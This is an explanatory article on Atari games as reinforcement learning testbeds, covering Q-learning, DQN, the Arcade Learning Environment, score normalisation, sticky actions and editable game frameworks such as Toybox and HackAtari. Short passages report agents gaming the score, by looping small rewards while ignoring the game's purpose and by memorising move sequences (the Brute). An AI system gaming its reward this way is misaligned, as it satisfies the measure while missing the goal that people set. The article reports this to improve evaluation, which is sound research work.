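# Arcade games as controlled testbeds for reinforcement learning and ethics experiments

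## Reinforcement learning and the arcade game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Since the early 2010s, researchers have trained and tested such programs on simple video games from the 1970s and 1980s, including Breakout, Amidar and Pac-Man. Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977. The games run on an emulator, software that imitates the console so that the original game program still works.

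Researchers at first used the games mainly to compare learning methods. They now also alter a game after training to find out what a program has learned from it. Some add a moral rule, such as a ban on eating the ghosts in Pac-Man, and observe whether the program follows it even when this lowers its score.

### The formal model, on one screen of Pac-Man

The agent is the program that chooses the actions. In Pac-Man, the state is the complete situation at a given moment: the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the remaining dots and the time left on any timers. The actions are the joystick moves. After each action the agent receives a reward, usually the change in the game's score, so eating a dot worth 10 points gives a reward of 10, and moving into an empty square gives 0. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can include chance, for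 example "go right nine times out of ten".

Together these parts form a Markov decision process (MDP). Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything from the game's history that matters for what happens next.

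The picture on the screen does not quite meet that condition. A still image of the maze does not show which way a ghost is moving, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) points out that many different emulator states look identical on screen. Strictly speaking, the screen is an observation of the state, and the game is a partially observable MDP. The common remedy is to give the agent the last four frames together, which reveals motion. Castro found that changing the number of frames has a large effect on how well an agent performs.

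### The objective

Eating the nearest dot may lead Pac-Man into a dead end, so the agent has to weigh the next reward against later ones. The standard objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … )

Here π is the policy, r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the second, and E is the average over any randomness in the game and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a 10-point dot counts for 10 if Pac-Man eats it now, 9 if he eats it one step later, and about 3.5 if he eats it ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, the dot ten steps away still counts for about 9.

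The agent looks for the policy with the highest value, and every MDP of this kind has one. Which policy that is depends on γ, which the researcher chooses. Researchers usually judge the finished agent on its undiscounted score, however. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, acknowledge this mismatch and report that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off points.

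### Q-learning, with numbers

Q-learning is a method for finding a good policy without a model of how the game works. Royal Holloway, University of London, traces it to Chris Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The method estimates a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. This is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. Once the Q-values are right, the agent takes the action with the highest one in each state.

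In the simplest version the agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entries start as arbitrary guesses. After every move the agent corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The new state is s′, and "max" means the largest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. The step size α sets how far the entry moves toward the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is a new estimate based on the reward just received and the largest Q-value in the new state. The target comes from the Bellman equation, in which the correct Q-value of an action exactly equals its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

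Return to Pac-Man beside the dot, and let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The table holds 12 for "right" in this state. The agent moves right, eats the dot and receives 10. In the new square the four entries are 20, 11, 6 and 4, so the largest is 20. The target is 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. The old entry was 16 too low, and the agent corrects a tenth of the error:

12 + 0.1 × (28 − 12) = 13.6

If the same situation comes up again and the later entries have not changed, the next update moves the entry to 15.04, and further visits bring it closer to 28. The dot also affects squares where there is nothing to eat. One square further left, the move to the right earns 0, but its target is now 0.9 × 13.6 = 12.24, because it leads to the square with the 13.6 entry. The value of a reward spreads backwards in this way, one step at a time, to the earlier moves that made it possible.

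The agent also has to try moves that look poor, since its guesses may be wrong. Under a common rule, it picks a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues began with purely random play and lowered ε to 0.1 over the first million frames. The update does not depend on this rule, because the target uses the best-looking next action whether or not the agent takes it.

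Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that values stored in a table converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The course notes *Q-Learning* give the usual requirement on the step sizes, the Robbins–Monro condition, which is that they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

### From the table to the deep Q-network

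A table with one entry per game state would be too large for a real Atari game. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, which allows up to 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, a number with 309 digits. Most of these never occur in play, but those that do are still far too many for an agent to visit. A table also does not let the agent apply what it learned on one screen to another that differs by a single dot.

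A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns pixels into Q-values. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reduced each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the network the last four frames. Two convolutional layers pass small filters over the image to pick out local patterns, a further layer of 256 units combines the results, and the output layer gives one Q-value for each action. The target is the same as before, but training shifts all the weights slightly, instead of overwriting one table entry, to shrink the squared difference between the target and the network's estimate.

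The network uses the same weights for every screen, so correcting its estimate for one screen changes its estimates for many others. This lets the network generalise, but it can also make training unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore used experience replay. They stored up to a million frames of the agent's recent experience and trained on random samples from it, so that runs of nearly identical screens did not dominate. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance dropped severely when the researchers switched experience replay off. The 2015 version of the DQN added a second network to compute the targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a frozen copy of the weights, refreshed only periodically, which keeps the target from shifting at every step.

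The result surprised people who knew the field. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many Master's theses had seemed to confirm this.

### What counts as an arcade game here

The term "arcade game" covers home-console games as well as arcade machines, since publishers converted nearly all the arcade games of the time for the Atari 2600. Four features of these games matter to an experimenter.

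- **A small set of actions.** The Atari joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. Many games need fewer.
- **Short episodes.** An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and it typically lasts minutes. There are exceptions: a full game of Pitfall! takes about 20 minutes.
- **A visible score.** The game itself awards the points, so nobody has to judge how well the agent played.
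- **Simple, fixed rules.** A whole game program fits into 2 to 4 kilobytes, and it does not change between one play and the next.

Even at this stage, the score needs to be interpreted with some caution. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the point of the game.

### The case for using such games

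Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) made the classic argument for using arcade games as testbeds in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The paper introduced the software of the same name (ALE), which remains the standard way to connect an agent to emulated Atari games. They wanted to test general competence on problems that were varied, interesting and created by an independent party.

Testing on a variety of games helps researchers spot methods that suit only one problem. Programmers wrote over 500 games for the Atari 2600, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventure games, and the ALE presents dozens of them to the agent through the same interface. A researcher can therefore tune a method on a few games and test it on others. When Bellemare and colleagues did this, a method that tried to detect objects on the screen did reasonably well on the games used for tuning and much worse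 on the unseen ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the DQN's use of one design across many games is more convincing than success on one hand-made task. The interface is still used, including for models it was not built to test. *AtariBench* (2026) uses it to test vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 20 fast-paced games.

The second premise is that the games are interesting, since they were made to challenge people. A game that people find hard probably demands some skill. Bellemare and colleagues also wanted each game to represent situations that an agent might meet in practice, but there is less support for this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concedes that nobody chose Atari as a perfect model of the physical world. A game that is hard for people is also not always hard for a program. In the first ALE experiments, a policy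 that did nothing got the best result in Tennis, because an agent that does not play loses no points.

Unlike most purpose-built tests, these games are presumed to be independent of the methods tested on them. A researcher who designs both the method and the test can favour the method without intending to. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), the game programmer John Carmack writes that with an environment built to test a pet idea, "you will inevitably make it easier to look good." Professional designers made the Atari games for players' enjoyment, decades before DQN existed. But researchers still decide which games to include, how to process the screen and how to turn points into rewards, so the experiment as a whole is not independent. Castro shows that the ranking of two well-known methods can change dramatically with the choice of games.

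Arcade games have two further practical advantages, speed and repeatability. The console produced 60 frames per second, and the ALE of 2013 could emulate up to 6,000. A common training run of 200 million frames would take more than 38 days at the original speed and a little over nine hours at the higher one, not counting the agent's own computation. The original games contain no source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same result. The ALE can also save the exact state of a game and restore it later, which lets an experimenter run two different continuations from the same moment. The drawback of this repeatability is that an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves.

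### When a researcher rewrites the game

The premise of independence fails once a researcher rewrites the game. In *JAXtari*, for example, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and be easy to edit. Their versions run at least one million steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with at most 360,000 for the fastest emulator-based system in their comparison, which ran on 128 conventional processor cores. They also state that their versions preserve the "human-designed, bias-free nature of Atari".

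For the unmodified games, that claim depends on how accurately the games were copied. Delfosse and colleagues aimed for games that are equally hard to learn rather than exact emulations. They used language models to help check the code against the original manuals, had people play both versions side by side, and compared learning curves on 15 games. The curves follow similar paths and end at scores of the same order of magnitude. This is reasonable evidence that the copies broadly preserve the original designers' choices, but details may differ, and an agent's policy may depend on them. The team says that a policy trained in one version cannot be expected to work directly in the other.

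JAXtari lets a researcher deliberately move the ladders in Kangaroo, turn bonuses into penalties, or penalize the agent for throwing punches. No independent designer makes these changes. Castro still prefers extending a familiar set of games to building a new set, because a new set carries a greater risk of experimenter bias. An altered Kangaroo does keep most of its original design, but the altered part is what the researcher is studying. A researcher who forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts decides what counts as a violation and how large the penalty is, and often also supplies the method that is supposed to learn the rule.

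## What the Arcade Learning Environment controls, and what it leaves uncontrolled

Most experiments with learning agents are comparisons, in which a researcher might train two agents on the same game and ask why one scores higher. The experiment is controlled when both agents face the same start and rules, and any randomness comes from a source the researcher knows. The researcher can then attribute a difference in scores to the agents. If one agent also played longer games or had a more responsive joystick, the cause of the difference would be unclear.

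The ALE controls the game itself, but researchers still decide how the agent sees the screen, how often it acts, how long it plays and how to summarise its scores. Machado and colleagues found that researchers had made these decisions in many different ways and often ignored the differences when comparing results.

### From the screen to the joystick and back

The ALE is a layer of software around Stella, an open-source Atari 2600 emulator. It resets the emulated console to the same initial state at the start of each episode. Many games have several modes and difficulty levels, which players of the original console chose with switches. Researchers have been able to set these in the ALE since December 2017. Two experiments have the same rules only if these settings match.

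The emulator produces a picture of 160 by 210 pixels, which the agent receives as its input. The researcher can supply the console's 1,024 bits of memory instead. In the first experiments, Bellemare and colleagues found that the agent that read the memory did no better overall than those that read the screen, even though memory holds the state of the game directly. They concluded that the picture contains structure that is hard to extract from the bits.

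Some objects appear only on every other frame. Human players did not notice the gaps because 1970s television screens faded slowly, but an agent that receives a single frame may miss a missile. Researchers therefore merge two successive frames, either by averaging their colours or by keeping the larger value of each pixel.

The agent responds with one of the joystick actions. Researchers usually apply frame skipping, where the ALE repeats the chosen action for several frames before the agent chooses again. With a skip of four, the agent makes 15 decisions per second of play. Frame skipping makes the game easier to learn and faster to run, but it sets the agent's reaction time, so agents with different skips play under different conditions.

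The ALE returns the change in the game's score as the reward. Point values vary widely between games, so many researchers rescale rewards to use the same learning method on every game. The DQN keeps only the sign of each reward, so every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. In Pac-Man, a DQN would receive the same reward for a 10-point dot as for a ghost worth many times more, even though the researcher later judges it on its actual game score.

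An episode ends when the game is over or when it reaches a frame limit. Without the limit, some games could last forever, such as Tennis when the agent refuses to serve. Bellemare and colleagues stopped each game after 18,000 frames, or five minutes. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* gives a default limit of 108,000 frames, or half an hour, for a newer part of the software that runs many copies of a game at once. In games where a good player can keep scoring indefinitely, the longer limit allows a much higher score.

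Some researchers also end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, as the DQN team did in 2015. This may teach the agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues point to later work in which it reduced performance, and they recommend ending episodes only when the game is over.

### Five games for tuning and fifty for testing

Tuning a method on some games and testing it on others guards against overestimating how well it works elsewhere. In the original 2013 ALE paper, Bellemare and colleagues adjusted settings such as the step size and the discount factor on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then drew 50 test games at random from 123 that met a few practical criteria, such as having a single-player mode.

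The test games were new to the method, but each agent learned its game from scratch, so none had to transfer skills from one game to another. For each game, the researchers ran 30 trials, each with 5,000 episodes of learning followed by 500 with learning switched off. In 40 of the 55 games, the learning agents beat simple baselines such as random play or holding down a single action.

Later researchers did not apply this safeguard consistently. Some chose their settings using the full collection of games, and others tuned them separately for each game. Machado and colleagues warn that with only 60 games in the standard set, methods can become tailored to those games, and they recommend returning to the split.

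### The deep Q-network and the human-normalised score

The best-known ALE results come from the 2015 version of DQN, which DeepMind tested on 49 games with the same network design and settings for each. According to Google Research, it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games, and on more than half it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human games tester. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back.

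The 75% figure is a human-normalised score, which places random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

In Alien, random play averaged 227.8 points, the human tester 6,875.4 and the DQN 3,069.3. The DQN therefore covered about 43% of the gap between random play and the human tester, calculated as 100 × (3,069.3 − 227.8) ÷ (6,875.4 − 227.8).

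The result depends heavily on who the human is. For their own comparison, Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games. In Seaquest, the beginner scored 156, random play 108 and one of their simple learning agents 665. The formula would give that agent 1,160%, which looks superhuman but mostly reflects how close the beginner was to random play. In Boxing, the beginner scored −2 and random play −1. An agent with 44 points, far ahead of both, would get −4,500%, because the beginner scored below random play and so made the denominator negative.

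A professional tester makes such results less likely but does not remove the problem. Bellemare and colleagues also note that people often play without trying to maximise their score and bring knowledge to the game that an agent lacks. A normalised score of 100% therefore means an agent matched one person's points under particular conditions. Later agents passed the human reference on every game in the standard set.

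### How the mean and the median mislead

Researchers who test a method on dozens of games want a single number to summarise its results. They can use the mean of the normalised scores, but one extreme game can dominate it. Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a secondary summary of the 2015 results, gives the DQN's score in Boxing as 1,707.9%. That score alone adds about 35 percentage points to the mean over 49 games. An agent that matched the DQN in Boxing and played at random in the other 48 would still average about 35%.

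Bellemare and colleagues met the same problem in Zaxxon, a shooting game. They normalised scores by the range of their simple baselines, and in Zaxxon the best baseline scored only 2 points. Their LSH method, which turns similar-looking screens into similar inputs, scored 3,365, well over a thousand times the range. LSH appeared far better than the other methods on average entirely because of this one game. But in a game-by-game comparison, their BASS method was significantly better than LSH in 36 games and significantly worse in 17.

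The median, the middle score when all the games are in order, is much less sensitive to extremes. *Rainbow* (2017) combined several improvements to the DQN in one agent and used the median over 57 games as its headline measure. By that measure, the new agent needed 7 million frames to match the DQN's best performance. But the median of 57 scores is the 29th, and it would not change if the 28 lowest scores all fell to zero. The DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come only after a long series of correct moves. Improving that score would not have changed the DQN's median unless the new score rose above the median.

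Reporting both the mean and the median can still hide large differences between agents. Suppose one agent scores 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120% on five games, and another scores 0, 0, 100, 100 and 300%. Both have a mean and median of 100%, yet the second agent has learned nothing in two of the games. Bellemare and colleagues suggested plotting the share of games on which a method reaches each score or better, which would make this difference visible.

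### Memorising a game

All of these measures assume that a high score reflects skill at the game. But the original games contain no randomness, so an agent can score highly by replaying a memorised sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute to demonstrate that an agent can exploit the repeatability of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). The Brute stores the sequences of actions and observations it has tried in a tree, along with the points each one earned. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, trying a branch once is enough to determine its outcome.

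In an earlier test, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues compared it on the five original tuning games with the DQN and with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that they ran on hand-designed descriptions of the screen. After 50 million frames, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders. It averaged only 1.1 points in Freeway, against about 32 for the other two, so memorising does not work well in every game. But a reader could not tell from the Asterix scores alone that the leading program was unable to react to a change in the game.

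### Sticky actions

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed adds a small amount of randomness to the joystick. On every frame, there is a fixed probability ς that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one:

executed action = the new action with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς

They recommended ς = 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or under 6 milliseconds. With a frame skip of four, the chance that a decision never takes effect is 1 in 256.

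An agent that watches the screen can correct for such small delays, but a memorised sequence quickly falls out of step with the game. If a sequence contains 20 action changes that must each arrive on the exact frame, the probability that all of them do is 0.75²⁰, about 1 in 300.

Machado and colleagues trained all three programs again with sticky actions. They also modified the Brute to estimate probabilities, so that it could in principle handle randomness. The table shows average scores over the last 100 training episodes for the deterministic game ("exact") and for sticky actions with ς = 0.25 ("sticky").

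| Game | Brute, exact | Brute, sticky | DQN, exact | DQN, sticky | Sarsa, exact | Sarsa, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

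With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while the DQN's scores barely moved in most games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affect only the Brute. That conclusion fits the DQN better than Sarsa, which lost almost a fifth of its score in both of those games. Sticky actions still clearly separate the Brute, which memorises, from the two programs that respond to the screen.

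Other researchers had tried different remedies:

- **Random waiting at the start.** The agent does nothing for a random number of frames before it begins. The game is still deterministic afterwards, so programs like the Brute continue to do well, and in Freeway the wait has no effect.
- **Starting from a point in a human's game.** This puts the agent in more varied situations, but it changes what a score means. An agent that joins a game of Pong late can no longer win all 21 points.
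- **Random actions.** The emulator sometimes replaces the agent's action with an arbitrary one. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can be fatal.
- **Random frame skips.** Each action lasts for a random number of frames, and the agent cannot react until they are over.

Sticky actions avoid most of these drawbacks. In Q*bert, an agent near the edge can release the joystick early, and the release will very probably take effect before the character jumps off. The method has a small theoretical drawback, because what happens next depends partly on the previous action, which the screen does not show.

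The researcher also controls the randomness. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that produces an apparently random series from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed and the same actions, the joystick sticks at the same moments, so another researcher can repeat the episode exactly. However, the layout, colours and enemies' rules do not change, and an agent may still depend on their details.

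### Differences between training runs

The agent's own random elements include its initial network weights, its exploratory moves and the samples it draws from stored experience. Two runs of the same method on the same game can therefore end with very different scores.

Machado and colleagues trained the DQN five times on each of 60 games. After 200 million frames, its average score in Asterix was 2,867, with a standard deviation between runs of 1,355. In Seaquest the average was 1,486 and the standard deviation 741, and in Space Invaders the average was 824 and the standard deviation 335. If two laboratories each trained one DQN on Space Invaders using the same method, their scores would typically differ by several hundred points.

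The famous 2015 results came from one training run per game. The error bars in Google Research's chart of them show how much each trained agent's score varied over 30 evaluation episodes, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

The DQN team also evaluated the best version of the agent found during training. The highest of many noisy scores is probably partly luck, so it overestimates the agent's ability unless the researcher tests that version again. Reporting the best version also hides instability, as in Centipede, where Sarsa reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, which makes such a drop visible.

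Researchers have since proposed reporting interval estimates, which give a range of plausible values instead of a single average. For example, the DQN's average score on Asterix fell from 3,423 after 100 million frames to 2,867 after 200 million. With five runs, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1,190 to 4,550 for the later average. The earlier average is well inside that range, so the decline may be due to chance. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which five runs are too few to check.

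For a summary over many games, researchers can use the bootstrap, which does not need that assumption. They draw at random from each game's runs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the summary. They do this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They can also replace the mean or median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the effect of a game like Boxing and uses more of the data than the median. However, it still ignores the games on which an agent does worst.

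No interval can make up for having very few runs. Machado and colleagues found that DQN improved significantly between 100 and 200 million frames in only 18 of 60 games, and they caution that five runs may be too few to detect real differences. Adding runs takes a lot of computation. Their DQN experiment alone involved 300 training runs and 60 billion frames, which would take more than 30 years at the console's original speed. An interval also covers only the randomness of the runs, not the choice of games, which Castro found can change the ranking of two methods.

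### Versions and defaults in 2026

The ALE is still under active development. Version 0.12.0 was released on May 29, 2026 (Farama Foundation, *ALE Release Notes*, 2026), and version 0.12.1 followed on August 16 (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *ale-py 0.12.1*, 2026). The software now reads the score and detects the end of the game in more than 100 Atari games.

Whether an agent faces sticky actions depends on how the researcher starts the game. Most researchers use Gymnasium, a common interface for reinforcement learning that gives each Atari game a name with a version number. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains both Gymnasium and the Arcade Learning Environment, v4 dropped sticky actions and v5 restored them.

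| Way of starting the game | Default probability of a sticky action |
|---|---|
| Gymnasium, NoFrameskip-v4 | 0 |
| Gymnasium, v5 | 0.25 |
| The ALE's own interface | 0.25 |
| The ALE's vector environment | 0 |

In 2025 the Farama Foundation cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210. It kept v5 because that version follows the recommendations Machado and colleagues published in a journal in 2018, and NoFrameskip-v4 because it is the most popular. Eight years after those recommendations, the most popular version still leaves sticky actions off by default. Researchers can turn them on with a single setting, and some may do so. The vector environment instead starts each game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30 by default, but this does not stop a program like the Brute.

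A version name does not always identify the same conditions either. When v5 appeared in September 2021, it used a frame skip of five and all 18 actions. Version 0.7.4 of the ALE, which the Farama Foundation dates to February 2022, changed the defaults to a skip of four and only the actions each game needs, but kept the name v5. Software errors can also affect results. From September 2024 to February 2025, because of a missing function, paddle movements had zero strength by default for anyone who called the ALE's C++ interface directly. In a paddle game such as Breakout, this fault affects the agent's main means of control, and a reader who sees only a low score could easily blame the learning method.

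## Frameworks that let the experimenter change the game

An experimenter can study a trained agent by watching it play, or by making an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of the game and comparing the agent's behaviour before and after. Watching alone often leaves several explanations open. The DQN's tunnel in Breakout looked like a plan to get the ball behind the wall, but an agent that merely tended to hit the ball towards one spot would also dig a tunnel there. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could build a wall with an almost finished tunnel in another column and see how soon the agent finishes it.

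The ALE has no direct way to build that wall. Researchers can alter what surrounds the game, for example by adding noise to the picture, making the joystick stick or rescaling the reward. Inside the game, they can only select a mode and difficulty level or return to a saved moment of play. A saved game is 1,024 unlabeled bits, and the games' source code is not public, so a researcher who wants to remove a brick first has to find out which bits represent it. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) points out that the experimenter therefore faces two black boxes, the agent and the game.

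An instrumented framework is a game environment in which the experimenter can read the internal state, change it and let play continue. Researchers have built such frameworks either by rewriting a game from scratch or by editing the memory of the original game while it runs. Others have designed simpler or computer-generated games for the same kind of research.

### Toybox

Foley and colleagues rewrote Atari games in Rust, a programming language suited to fast programs, and called the result Toybox. Their 2018 experiments used Breakout, a paddle game. By the time of the group's second *TOYBOX* paper (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), the suite also included Space Invaders, a shooter, and Amidar, a maze game. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and avoids patrolling enemies, with rules similar to Pac-Man's but simpler.

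Each game divides its data into config and state. Config holds what normally stays the same throughout an episode, such as the board layout and the rules for the enemies. State holds what can change from one frame to the next, such as the ball's position. The experimenter can pause a game at any moment, export and edit its state, and resume play from the edited version.

Tosch and colleagues set four requirements for Toybox. It had to run entirely on the CPU, including for rendering, because they expected the learning program to occupy the GPU. It had to be at least as fast as the emulated original. Researchers had to be able to rearrange the bricks, the Amidar board or the aliens by editing data, without knowing Rust or recompiling the game. It also had to work through OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, so that researchers could substitute it for the ALE version of the same game.

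The group had three uses in mind. The main one is to specify something a competent agent should be able to do and then test whether a trained agent can do it, which the group compares to acceptance testing in software engineering. Researchers can also monitor the game's internal state during training to notice early that an agent is stuck. Finally, they can vary a few settings, such as the speed of the ball, to produce a family of related games, then train agents on some of them and test on the rest.

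### Giving Amidar new enemies

Putting an enemy next to the player is an obvious way to test whether an agent trained on Amidar has learned to avoid enemies, but it would probably not work in the original game. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that its enemies follow fixed loops, most likely stored as a list of positions. A moved enemy would jump to the next position on its list a moment later.

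The researcher therefore has to change the rule that moves the enemies. Toybox offers four: the fixed loops, a diagonal bouncing pattern that people had believed the game to use, random turns at every junction, and pursuit of the player. Switching to pursuit takes five steps:

1. Export the Config as JSON, a text format that lists settings by name.
2. Empty the list of enemies.
3. Add five new enemies of the type "target player". Each entry gives a starting position and a direction, along with a blank field for where the enemy has seen the player.
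4. Write the Config back and reset the game.
5. Let the trained agent play 30 trials, each lasting until the player dies or a step limit runs out, and record what happens at every step.

The new enemies wander at random until the player comes into their line of sight, then head towards the player. The board, scoring and joystick work as before, so a consistent change in the agent's results points to the enemies' behaviour. One trial would not be enough because the agent's choices are partly random.

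Other edits are equally small. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, five degrees apart, and built the nearly finished tunnels described above, with one test for each brick. Each experiment took at most 200 lines of code, not counting the code that loaded the trained agents.

### How fast and how faithful Toybox is

Tosch and colleagues measured speed on a MacBook Air. The table lists speeds in thousands of frames per second, first for the games alone ("raw") and then through Gym, which is how most researchers would use them.

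| Game | ALE, raw | Toybox, raw | ALE, Gym | Toybox, Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Toybox runs Breakout more than four times as fast as the ALE. Running the games through Gym slows both systems by about 95%, however, and Toybox is then only about twice as fast in Breakout and a third faster in Space Invaders.

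A fast copy is of little use if it plays differently from the original. The most direct check is to feed the same sequence of joystick moves to both versions and compare the pictures frame by frame. Tosch and colleagues did this and got similar but not identical frames. They explain that an exact match should not be expected because the original source code is unavailable, there are no formal specifications, and working out a complex program purely from its behaviour is extremely difficult. The informal specifications also contain errors. For example, the Atari manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. Foley and colleagues add that much of an Atari game's behaviour comes from the console's hardware and from stored tables, so reproducing every quirk is nearly impossible.

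The group therefore tested whether the copies are equivalent for a learning agent. They used three standard learning methods, A2C, ACKTR and PPO, which adjust the policy directly rather than deriving it from Q-values. For each game, they trained ten agents per method, using different random seeds, for 50 million steps. Each of the 30 agents then played the game 30 times, and the group compared scores and rankings between Toybox and the ALE.

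Toybox's developers found its scores "sufficiently similar" to those in ALE and the rankings roughly equivalent. This is only moderate evidence that the games match, because they set no numerical standard for similarity and had tuned the copies during development so that trained agents would perform comparably, which partly explains the agreement. The comparison fails for Space Invaders scores because Toybox contains only the first level, while the ALE agents reached later ones. It works best for Amidar, where play varies little from one game to the next.

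### Editing the memory of the original game

Tosch and colleagues described their experiments as impossible in the ALE. In its 2018 paper, the group more carefully called them untestable unless researchers spent a lot of time working out what each memory location does. Other researchers have since done that work.

An early tool, AtariARI, labelled some of the memory locations that hold useful information, such as the player's position. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea. It reads the memory and gives the agent or researcher a list of the objects in the game, with properties such as position, colour and orientation, alongside the usual picture. This takes little computation because the software looks up the objects in memory instead of recognising them on the screen.

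Once researchers know where a game keeps an object's position, they can also write to that location. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does this using OCAtari's map of the memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours. Setting these cells to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same number makes the cars drive side by side.

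Other edits require finding out which memory cell controls the game's behaviour. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites the new value at the next step. HackAtari uses cell 21 for a variation called Lazy Enemy, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. At each step, the software checks the ball's direction. If the ball is heading for the agent, the software writes the opponent's old position back into memory, which cancels any move the game has just made. When the ball heads back towards the opponent, the opponent plays normally.

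HackAtari can make changes at every step, as in Pong, or only when a game starts, for instance to begin Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze. It can also replace the reward without changing the game's memory. The 2024 version offered 50 variations on 16 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) counted more than 224 variations on more than 33 games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They report that memory edits add negligible time to emulation. However, a general tool for recolouring any pixel is slow, so the 2024 paper recommends it for testing rather than training.

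Editing a game from outside can put it in a state its programmers never planned for, so it is worth checking that the game is still playable. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents directly on their HackAtari variations and concluded that the agents could master them. Their table supports this for seven of the nine variations. In the other two, Donkey Kong without barrels and Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, the trained agents still scored zero. Human players did very well in both, so the edits had not broken the games. Removing the dangers probably also removed the easy points that the agents had been learning from.

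The main limit of this approach is that it can change only what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, HackAtari can remove the monkeys but cannot move the ladders, because the game does not store the ladders' positions in memory.

### Simplified and generated games

If a research question does not depend on the details of an Atari game, the researcher can leave most of them out. Young and Tian (2019) built *MinAtar*, a set of miniature versions of Seaquest, Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. They argue that an Atari agent must both extract useful information from pixels and learn how to act on it. Many researchers are interested mainly in how agents learn to act, but spend much of their computing time on extracting information from pixels.

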